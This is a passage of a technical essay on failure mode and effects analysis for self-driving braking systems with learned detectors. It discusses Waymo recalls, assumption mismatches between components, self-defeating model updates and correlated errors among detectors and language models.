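Neither the old feature nor the new predictions had caused this behaviour on its own. Waymo does not state in its filing that the prediction method was learned from data, although such methods in self-driving cars usually are. The repair may also have been incomplete. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars because most of the known school-bus violations had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

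### Rewriting the hazard as a failure

A defender of FMEA could argue that all these hazards fit into the table. The braking team could add a row for the planner with the failure mode "fails to brake for an overturned lorry". Or it could treat a labelling guide that omits overturned vehicles as a faulty requirement, which is a systematic fault. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures.

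After an accident, investigators routinely redescribe behavior that met the specification as a component failure. Leveson counts the Mars Polar Lander as a loss in which every component operated as specified, but the review board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, attributes the engine shutdown to a "software error". Waymo did something similar after an empty robotaxi detected flood water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company wrote that on fast roads its car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane", which could be entered as a failure mode in an FMEA worksheet.

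Critics reply that a team can write the row only once it knows of the hazard. The row for the planner also names the wrong item. The planner cannot brake for an object missing from its list, and an engineer sent to repair it would find no fault.

The reply is right about the lorry but too sweeping. Every method, including STPA, depends on somebody thinking of the hazard. STPA prompts analysts to look for commands that are unsafe in context even when nothing has failed. The methods differ in how much their steps help analysts find hazards. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers may not have gone through such steps thoroughly, since JPL found that the project had not adequately considered potential failure modes in some cases and had never tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

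A functional FMEA needs less foresight than one based on components. Its rows list what the system must do instead of its parts, so a team can carry it out before anyone has chosen the components. For the function "stop the car before it hits anything in its path", the standard checklist entry "failure to operate when required" gives the row "does not brake for an obstacle", with a severity of 10. The team doesn't first have to think of a particular obstacle, such as a lorry. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) lists FMEA among the methods that can reveal design mistakes and performance limitations early in development, but it states this as background and does not test it.

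The critics' reply therefore doesn't apply to a functional FMEA's identification of the hazard, but it does apply to the triggering conditions. Everyone on the project already knew that a braking system might not brake. They needed to know that the radar filter and the labelling guide together leave out stationary objects of unlisted shapes. To find that out, the team has to reason down from the row, as it would for the late stop, but it wrote the row before either design decision had been made. The row also covers the hazard only if the team worded the function broadly. If the function is "brake for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles", no row covers a fallen tree.

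The people who can see one decision may not be able to see the other. Nouri and colleagues interviewed 14 car-safety experts, 12 of whom confirmed that carmakers and their suppliers do not share full technical details. If one supplier makes the radar detector and another makes the camera detector, each can complete a careful FMEA without learning what the other leaves out.

Identifying a hazard does not always prevent it either. In spring 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo had updated every car by 29 June, and by then an analyst could easily have added "enters a closed freeway lane" to the failure mode table. Yet Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars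 entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo recalled all 4,488 cars and took them off freeways while it worked on a remedy. This restriction protects road workers even though the company has not yet found every condition that sends a car into a closed lane.

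## Mismatched assumptions between a model and the components that use its output

The engineers who set the radar detector to discard stationary echoes assumed that the camera detector would report stationary objects. But the camera detector's labelling guide does not cover a vehicle on its side, so the car hits the overturned lorry. Such mistakes are common where one component uses another's output, and they are harder to avoid when that output comes from a learned model.

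### Contracts between components

Engineers can write such dependencies down as contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs and surroundings with a guarantee about its output. The component satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. When one component (the producer) supplies another (the consumer), the two fit together if

producer's guarantee ⇒ consumer's assumption,

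where the arrow means "implies". An assumption mismatch is a connection for which this implication fails. Both components can then satisfy their own contracts while the system misbehaves, because the consumer's contract requires nothing of it when its assumption is false. A mismatch does harm only when the producer's output falls outside what the consumer needs, so it can go unnoticed for years.

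In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) apply contracts to a simplified emergency braking system. Three sensors estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the system uses the median estimate. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a learned camera system, has no guarantee. When the conditions for the radar and the laser both hold, at least two of the three estimates are accurate. The median is then accurate whatever the camera's estimate is, because it is either one of the two accurate estimates or a value between them. They could therefore prove that the distance is accurate in those conditions and use their simulated tests for all the others. This gave them a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

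The proof works because it does not rely on the camera. The system may depend on the camera in rain or behind a motorcycle, so the researchers had to test those cases instead.

Makers of learned components rarely offer guarantees because they have no specification to derive them from. They can offer an accuracy figure, such as "finds 99 percent of pedestrians", but this leaves out much that a component using the output may depend on, including what the confidence scores mean and whether misses tend to occur one after another.

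Some researchers try to estimate a guarantee from data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which map each true state of a vehicle to a set of outputs that should include the perception module's output in that state. Researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing. A perception contract holds only for a stated part of the environment, so engineers still have to know when the vehicle has left that part.

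### Common mismatches

The braking system could contain at least six kinds of mismatch.

| Subject | What the producer supplies | What the consumer's designers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | The new camera detector gives a score of 0.75 to reports that the old one scored at 0.85 | Scores mean what they meant when the team tuned the planner |
| Class definitions | The camera detector labels a person walking a bicycle as a cyclist | Cyclists move at riding speed |
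| Coordinate frames | Distances start at the camera, behind the windscreen | Distances start at the front bumper |
| Timing | Each report carries the time at which processing finished | The time is when the camera took the picture |
| Input range | New camera software brightens night images | Images look like those in the detector's training data |
| Distribution of errors | The detectors' misses come in runs | Misses are scattered at random |

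Suppose a perception model measures the distance to a pedestrian from the camera, but the planner reads it as the distance from the bumper. If the bumper is 1.8 metres ahead of the camera, the planner treats every pedestrian as 1.8 metres farther away than they are. If processing takes 150 milliseconds and the planner treats the measurement as current, this adds 2.1 metres to the error at 50 kilometres an hour. A written contract between the teams may not prevent such errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are insufficient if the interface does not preserve the meaning they depend on. For instance, both teams could sign a contract for "distance to the pedestrian, accurate to 20 centimetres" and measure it from different points.

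For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) interviewed 20 practitioners in 2019 and 2020. They identified 140 mismatches and traced them to 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on, which they sorted into seven categories and 34 subcategories. Information about the trained model was the largest category, at 36 percent. Of that category, 17 percent concerned missing test cases and data, another 17 percent missing specifications or interface descriptions, and 14 percent information the recipient needed to interpret the model's output. In a follow-up survey with 31 responses, all ten software engineers rated guidance on interpreting the output as important or very important.

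These figures show what kinds of information go missing, but not how often a mismatch endangers anyone. Most of the interviewees were data scientists, all were contacts of the researchers, and the consequences included slow systems and extra code as well as wrong results. Lewis and colleagues also counted only problems that sharing information would have prevented, so the study cannot show how many would remain if everyone documented their work. *TEC*, a tool from the same institute (CMU SEI), lets users check for mismatches during development, deployment and maintenance. The researchers originally planned for such tools to compare written descriptions of the components. Such a comparison can find the scoring mismatch in the table only if somebody has recorded what the scores mean.

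### A better detector and a car that does not brake

Suppose the camera detector attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each report, and the tracker passes the score on. The planner brakes for a pedestrian only if the score is at least 0.8. The team chose 0.8 because it was the lowest threshold that kept needless braking acceptably rare in test drives with the old detector.

The old detector was overconfident, since only 75 percent of the reports it scored at 0.85 were correct. The team replaces it with a more accurate detector that is also better calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right, so the same reports now score 0.75.

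| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found in the acceptance test | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| False reports per hour of driving | 40 | 25 |
| Score for a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Planner's response | Brakes | Does not brake |

The acceptance test counts a pedestrian as found if the score is at least 0.5, so the new detector passes with better results than the old one. The unchanged planner also passes, because its tests replay object lists recorded with the old detector, in which the pedestrian at dusk scores 0.85. On the road, the planner receives a score of 0.75 from the new detector, and the car does not brake.

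The problem is easy to fix once the team knows about it. If 70 percent of the old detector's reports with a score of 0.8 were correct, setting the planner's threshold to 0.7 restores its former behaviour. To discover the problem beforehand, the team would have to test the new detector and the planner together on pedestrians who score between 0.7 and 0.8. Tests on pedestrians at noon, who might score 0.98 with either detector, would not reveal it.

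It is hard to say which component is at fault. The planner needed the detector's old scoring scale, but the planner's developers never wrote this down, and the detector's developers never promised to keep the scale.

### When a better component makes the system worse

Researchers had noticed before 2020 that improving one model can harm a system. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues describe an experiment on 1,000 photographs. They paid online workers to correct each component's output by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the new captions. Correcting the list of objects in a photograph of a teddy bear made its caption worse.

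| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Corrections helped overall, so the teddy bear is an exception. But correcting the activities brought no benefit, even though the corrected lists were better. The language model could not always form a sensible sentence from the right verb, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but improving the ranker helped more. A component's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the system would gain from improving it, which is a problem for an FMEA team that chooses its repairs row by row.

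Nushi and colleagues explain that a component tuned to suppress an earlier component's errors may fail in new ways once someone corrects those errors. Kästner and colleagues add that a model can learn to compensate for common mistakes in its inputs. In contract terms, such a model relies on an assumption about its supplier's errors that no engineer wrote down.

Retuning or retraining the consumer after every change to the producer may not be enough, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail*. The paper defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves one model by its own test but worsens a second model that uses its output, even after engineers retrain the second model. The braking example does not meet this definition, because a new threshold solves the problem.

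To explain how retraining can fail, they split the second model's excess error (its error beyond that of the best possible system) into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error is the part of the second model's error that would remain even if it made the best possible use of the first model's output. It rises if the first model's new version discards information that the second needs. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by treating all dogs alike, which hurts a second model that identifies breeds. Approximation error arises when the second model is too simple to make full use of its input. If separating two classes in the improved output requires a curved boundary, a model that can draw only straight lines may do worse than before. Estimation error comes from limited training data, and it rises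 if the second model needs more examples to learn from the improved output.

When a third model uses the output of two upstream models, the upstream error includes a further part, which Wu and colleagues call compatibility error. The best version of one upstream model depends on the other. If the two make opposite mistakes, the third model may learn to cancel them out, and correcting only one can undo the cancellation. An improvement can also make one upstream model's output a copy of the other's, so the third model loses an independent source of information. A braking system that relies on both camera and radar faces the same risk when their errors become more alike.

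Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system that finds cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. Its first model estimates disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the left and right images. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so distant objects have small disparities. At twice the distance, the same small error in disparity causes about four times the error in depth.

The researchers trained one version of this model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second version did better on their chosen test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 against 1.28. They trained separate detectors for cars and pedestrians on the output of each version, using two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table shows average precision for three-dimensional detection, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and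 makes fewer false reports.

| Detector | With the original disparity model | With the improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby ones | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby ones | 44.10 | 46.14 |

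The car detectors got slightly worse, probably because of errors in the upstream model's output. The improved model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the data were far away.

The pedestrian result is more surprising because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved model was better. Wu and colleagues think the detectors found it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like because their training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes were noisier with the improved model. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training data, both detectors did better with the improved disparity model than with the original.

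For Point-RCNN, however, this only brought the score back to 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had achieved with the original disparity model and all the training data. Frustum PointNet did improve, from 43.02 to 46.14. The large drop of nearly seven points occurred with only one of the two designs. The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but it covers too few models to show how common they are.

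### Model updates in 2025 and 2026

The closest parallel to the 0.8 threshold comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), which studied automated pipelines where a language model scores research proposals and developers replace the model without changing the prompts or the threshold. After an update from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6, the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals widened from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations, so by that measure the new model was the better judge. But it was also about a third of a standard deviation more lenient, and 37 percent of the proposals selected as the top 30 percent changed.

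Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change. If all scores move together, the user can adjust the scale. If the order of the items changes, adjusting the scale cannot restore it, so the user has to score everything again. If the scores no longer distinguish between items, the user should not deploy the new model. After an update to a Mistral model, for example, 93 percent of the scores were identical. The braking team can repair its system with a new threshold because the new detector's scores moved together. If the new detector had scored some pedestrians below some shadows, no threshold would separate the two.

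A regression test based on total accuracy can miss such reshuffling. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, had developers declare in advance which inputs an update should affect, and then counted the decisions that changed on other inputs. When they updated two language models for medical or legal questions, accuracy on other subjects moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7 to 13 percent of the decisions on those subjects switched between right and wrong.

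Usama and Qadir's method compares the old and new models' decisions and needs no correct answers. The braking team could do something similar by running both detectors on the same recorded drives and listing every case where the planner's decision changes. The figures may not apply to detectors, because Usama and Qadir tested language models, mainly on multiple-choice questions.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses a compatibility score that Bansal and others proposed in 2019. The score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. The new camera detector could have a perfect score on detections, since it still finds the pedestrian at dusk. The score would drop only if the team calculated it from the planner's decisions to brake.

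Updates with higher compatibility scores tend to improve a model less. Usama and Qadir trained the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on other inputs, which reduced unwanted changes three- to sevenfold in some updates. In one of two models, however, this training also removed part of a small gain on medical questions.

Developers can also check compatibility automatically before an upgrade goes live. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports tests of such a system for embodied agents. With the default settings, the first screening blocked 75 percent of faulty upgrades. Loosening the thresholds by 10 percent halved this share, and tightening them by 10 percent raised it to 100 percent. Neither change blocked any good upgrades. Developers therefore also have to tune the thresholds of the checks.

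### The same problem in ordinary software

Kästner and colleagues describe another example from ordinary software, involving two plugins for WordPress, a program for publishing blogs. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. Each plugin does what its author intended, but if the second runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a smiling face, and the first no longer recognises the tag.

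Better contracts would not easily solve this. If each plugin's contract assumed an untouched blog post, nobody could use two plugins together. If it allowed for any change another plugin might have made, its author could guarantee almost nothing. Kästner and colleagues conclude that engineers have always built systems on weak or partly wrong specifications, and that this usually works. They recommend methods engineers already use, such as testing components together, isolating them from one another, and planning how to settle conflicts, for example by having a car drive at the lowest of several suggested speeds.

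The plugin developers can work out exactly what each plugin does and agree on who should change their code, but the braking team cannot do this for a detector because nobody can state in full which score it should give to each image.

### What a component FMEA would find

An ordinary FMEA can catch a mismatch if one side's output violates a written standard. If the interface document requires distances to be measured from the front bumper, a distance measured from the windscreen is a wrong output. The row "reports an object at the wrong distance" covers it, even if the analyst never thought of this cause. A wrong time stamp can be covered in a similar way. The brightened night images are a poor input, so they belong in the cause column of the row for missed pedestrians.

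The other three mismatches in the table are harder to catch because neither side's output is wrong by its own standard. The camera detector follows its labelling guide when it calls a person walking a bicycle a cyclist. A detector that misses several times in a row can still meet its accuracy target. A score of 0.75 is more accurate than one of 0.85, so it does not match any of the detector's failure modes.

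Even so, the braking team's FMEA might have a row for the score. An analyst examining the planner could write "does not brake for a listed pedestrian", with the cause "threshold too high". *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) lists a similar cause in an FMEA of the data preparation for an image generator, where wrongly set filter thresholds could let sensitive data through.

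This row goes out of date when the detector is replaced. The team would have given it a low occurrence rating because the threshold worked well on test drives with the old detector. The new detector changes the design, so the team has to revise the worksheet. It will probably lower the ratings in the detector's rows, because the new detector misses fewer pedestrians. The planner's row should now have a much higher rating, but the planner has not changed, and no column of the worksheet records that its threshold depends on the detector's scores. An interface FMEA, which treats the connection between two components as a separate item, would give the team a place to record this dependency.

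## Errors that several models share

An interface FMEA has no row for errors that the camera and radar detectors share, because the two are not connected. The danger is that both will miss the same person. How often they do depends partly on whether their misses are correlated, which engineers can't measure by testing only one detector.

### The joint error rate

Suppose each detector misses a pedestrian with probability p. If the errors are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian with probability p². Otherwise the joint rate also depends on the correlation r between the errors. This is 0 when a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, and 1 when the two always miss the same people. For two detectors with equal error rates,

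joint error rate = p² + r p (1 − p).

If two models each err with probability p = 0.01 and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, the probability that both err on the same input is 0.0001 + 0.00297 = 0.00307, about 31 times the 0.0001 expected if their errors were independent.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, by Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), makes it easier to picture. The paper models one classifier as copying another's answer some of the time and answering independently otherwise. If the two are equally accurate, the probability of copying equals a standard measure of shared errors, which in this case is the same as r. The radar detector therefore behaves as if it copied the camera detector's result for 30 percent of pedestrians and classified the rest independently. Copying produces a joint miss for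 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 of pedestrians, and independent misses that coincide add 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00007.

| Correlation between the errors | Joint misses per 100,000 pedestrians | Multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 307 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 604 | 60 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

A second detector is worth having even when the errors are correlated. If each detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and r = 0.3, the second catches 69 percent of the pedestrians that the first misses, compared with 99 percent if the errors were independent. If both miss rates fall to 1 in 1,000 and r stays at 0.3, joint misses fall about tenfold, whereas they would fall a hundredfold under independence.

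### What two FMEA rows leave out

A team that relies on the two detectors to back each other up might write these rows, shortened here.

| Item | Failure mode | Effect at the next level | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Misses a pedestrian | Object list depends on radar alone | Covered by the radar detector |
| Radar detector | Misses a pedestrian | Object list depends on the camera alone | Covered by the camera detector |

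Each row is true if the other detector is working, as the analyst assumes under the single-failure rule. If the detectors in two braking systems each miss 1 percent of pedestrians, but their errors are independent in the first system and correlated in the second (r = 0.3), the two worksheets would be identical, although the second system would miss 31 times as many pedestrians.

The Department of Defense's exception for backups helps a little. An analyst who applies it to the radar detector assumes that the camera detector has already missed the pedestrian and asks how often the radar detector misses the person too. This happens in 31 percent of such cases, but the figure readily available for the occurrence rating is the radar detector's overall error rate of 1 percent.

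### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers met the same problem in ordinary software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output wins. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. (This is the same Leveson who later criticised decomposition.)

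In one experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Two programmers had overlooked the same way for three points to form a straight line. This error made one program fail on 231 inputs and the other on 37 of those same inputs.

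Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entrance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake, drawing the wrong kind of circle around three points, appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

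Voting still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 times and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. Voting did much less against the shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Mixing models also helps, but only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions from a mix of models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30 percent.

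Programmers who never speak to each other can fail together because some inputs are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a model on this idea. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers who might have written the program whose version would fail on x. The average of θ over all inputs is the error rate p of a typical version. Two versions chosen at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and averaging this over the inputs gives

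joint error rate = p² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so versions fail independently only in that case.

Suppose 3 percent of pedestrians wear dark clothing at night, and each of two detectors misses a third of them and no one else. Each detector's error rate is 1 percent. Among the people in dark clothing, the errors are independent, so the detectors both miss the same ninth of them, or 0.33 percent of all pedestrians. That is 33 times the rate a team would calculate by multiplying the overall error rates, even though the detectors have never influenced each other.

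Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one population, which does not fit a camera and a radar. With two kinds of detector, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance. If people who are hard for the camera to detect are easy for the radar, the covariance can be zero or negative, which is the reason for combining different sensors. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe software versions whose chance of failing together varies with the input. In the example, r is about 0.33 over all pedestrians but zero among those in dark clothing.

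### What couples learned models

Shared training data is one reason that models make the same errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in photographs (*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*). When both networks learned from the same images, their errors correlated at about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. With separate images, the correlations fell to 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the method of setting the initial weights made almost no difference, although the architectures differed by only one layer. Training the networks to avoid each other's errors brought the average correlation down to zero but made them less accurate.

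Labels can cause detectors that use different sensors to make the same errors. People find radar echoes hard to read, so the braking team might label its radar recordings by looking at camera images taken at the same moment. A pedestrian too poorly lit for the labeller to see would then be missing from both the camera and the radar labels. Both detectors would learn to ignore such people, and a test that used the same labels would not count these misses as errors.

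Many developers start from a pretrained base model and adapt it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. Two of Meta's models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong answer in 97 percent of the cases where both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so in 99.9 percent of such cases, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. A carmaker that buys two detectors from different suppliers could be unaware that both were adapted from the same base model.

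Detectors can also fail together because they observe the same scene. Heavy snow can degrade a camera and a radar together, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both. Faults between the sensors and the detectors can cause shared errors too. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software that combines sensor data often assumes that the sensors degrade independently. This assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar. It can fail when calibration is wrong or data arrive late, and a miscalibrated sensor can still appear to work normally.

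### How strong the correlations are

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same recorded drives from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. They recorded whether each detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages.

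| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 metres | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
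| Pedestrians, any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |

Distant objects are hard for both detectors to detect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Distance only partly explains the shared misses, because within each distance band the detectors still miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. The correlation is lowest at short range, where a car in town would have to brake, which is encouraging for designers who rely on two sensors. The miss rates are high partly because the data include distant and half-hidden objects. Cao and colleagues did not test radar or separate the results by weather, so the figures are only a rough guide to the braking system.

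The camera and lidar detectors in the nuScenes test were separate, but their errors still correlated. This counts against a claim in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), which proposes separate sensing channels, each able to drive the car without the other, and holds that this provides independence as well as redundancy. Separate channels do keep mud on a camera lens from disabling the whole system.

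Researchers have measured shared errors in far more language models than detectors. When two of the 71 models that Kim and colleagues compared were both wrong on a question from one set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. These are rates of agreement among errors, not values of r, because they leave out how often two models are wrong together.

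Being from the same company raised agreement between models by only two percentage points on the first set and about seven on the second, so most of the agreement was between models from different companies. Similarly, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 between the errors of 15 models on numerical estimates, and these were no stronger within a model family than across families. Errors in the answer key, which would make correct models look wrong together, explained little of the correlation.

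More accurate models also made more similar errors in Kim and colleagues' data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If the trend holds for detectors, which neither team tested, r will rise as p falls, so better detectors will reduce joint misses by less than the formula predicts for a fixed r.

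Adding more models helps less and less. By a standard formula, k models whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) r) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, which judged how the meanings of two sentences were related in each of 1,000 cases. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. By the same formula, any number of models with this correlation would be worth at most about 2.6 votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two on similar tasks. Both studies took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed,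 so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of FMEA can answer that shared causes do not belong in an FMEA table because safety engineers have a separate analysis for them. Part 9 of ISO 26262 calls for an analysis of dependent failures, in which the team checks whether items meant to back each other up could fail from a common cause or make each other fail. Knight and Leveson made a similar point in 1986, writing that hardware designers do not rely on redundancy alone but also search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, and that software might need equivalent techniques.

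Engineers have long used the beta-factor model to estimate how often shared causes make safety equipment fail together. It assumes that a fraction β of each item's failures comes from causes that affect both items at once. The joint rate is then about βp + (1 − β)²p², so for small error rates β plays the same role as r. For hardware, engineers commonly choose β by scoring a checklist, and typical values are between 1 and 10 percent. With β at 5 percent, two detectors that each miss 1 percent of pedestrians would both miss 0.059 percent. If r is really 0.3, the true rate is five times as high. The model can be used for learned detectors, but the usual values of β may be much too low for them.

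Typical checklists were also written for other kinds of equipment. The table compares the kinds of questions they contain with the couplings between learned detectors.

| What the detectors share | Typical question | Would it find the coupling? |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply, clock or mounting | Do the items share a resource or an input? | Yes |
| Rain, snow or darkness | Can one environmental condition disable both? | Only if the team considers what the networks can recognise as well as whether the hardware keeps working |
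| Architecture or pretrained base model | Are the items identical? | Often not, because the finished networks differ |
| Training scenes or labels | Did the same process produce both? | Perhaps, if the team treats data collection as part of development |
| Pedestrians who are hard for any detector to find | None | No, because the detectors need not share any part or process |

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448* (2019) adapts dependent failure analysis to learned components. Its example of a dependency between models is two networks that use the same camera, which analysts would already find by asking the first question in the table.

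A team could easily add questions about data, labels and base models. Hard inputs are a bigger problem, because a search for shared causes may find none. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests modelling common factors with Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables and the probabilities that link them. The braking team could include "dark clothing at night" as a variable that affects both detectors, but it would first have to know about this condition and then measure each detector's error rate in it.

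The reply is therefore right about where shared errors belong, and the team can use it to repair the two rows. The entry "Covered by the other detector" is acceptable if it refers to an analysis of how often both detectors fail together, but otherwise it is an untested assumption.

### How much data the team needs

A strong correlation is easy to detect. In tests with 10,000 pedestrians, the expected number of joint misses is one if the detectors' errors are independent and 31 if their correlation is r = 0.3. The team should count each pedestrian once, not once per frame, because a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

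Showing that the correlation is low takes much more data. To be 95 percent confident that the joint rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the team needs to test about 30,000 pedestrians without a joint miss. If it could assume independence, it would only have to show that each detector misses at most 1 in 100, which takes about 370 pedestrians per detector with no misses. This saving is a major attraction of redundancy, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that confirming a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

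They also calculated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them raises it to 37 billion. Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*: experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

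Small tests can understate how much models share errors. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the confidence interval for their measure of shared errors was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, and wider for very accurate classifiers. If one detector happens to make no errors in the test, the measure is zero whatever the other does.

Cars already on the road can supply only part of the missing data. Their software can log every time just one detector reports a pedestrian, and the team can use these disagreements to find each detector's weaknesses. When both detectors miss someone, there is no disagreement to log, so the team needs a person or another sensor to establish that someone was there.

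## Errors that become dangerous through time and feedback

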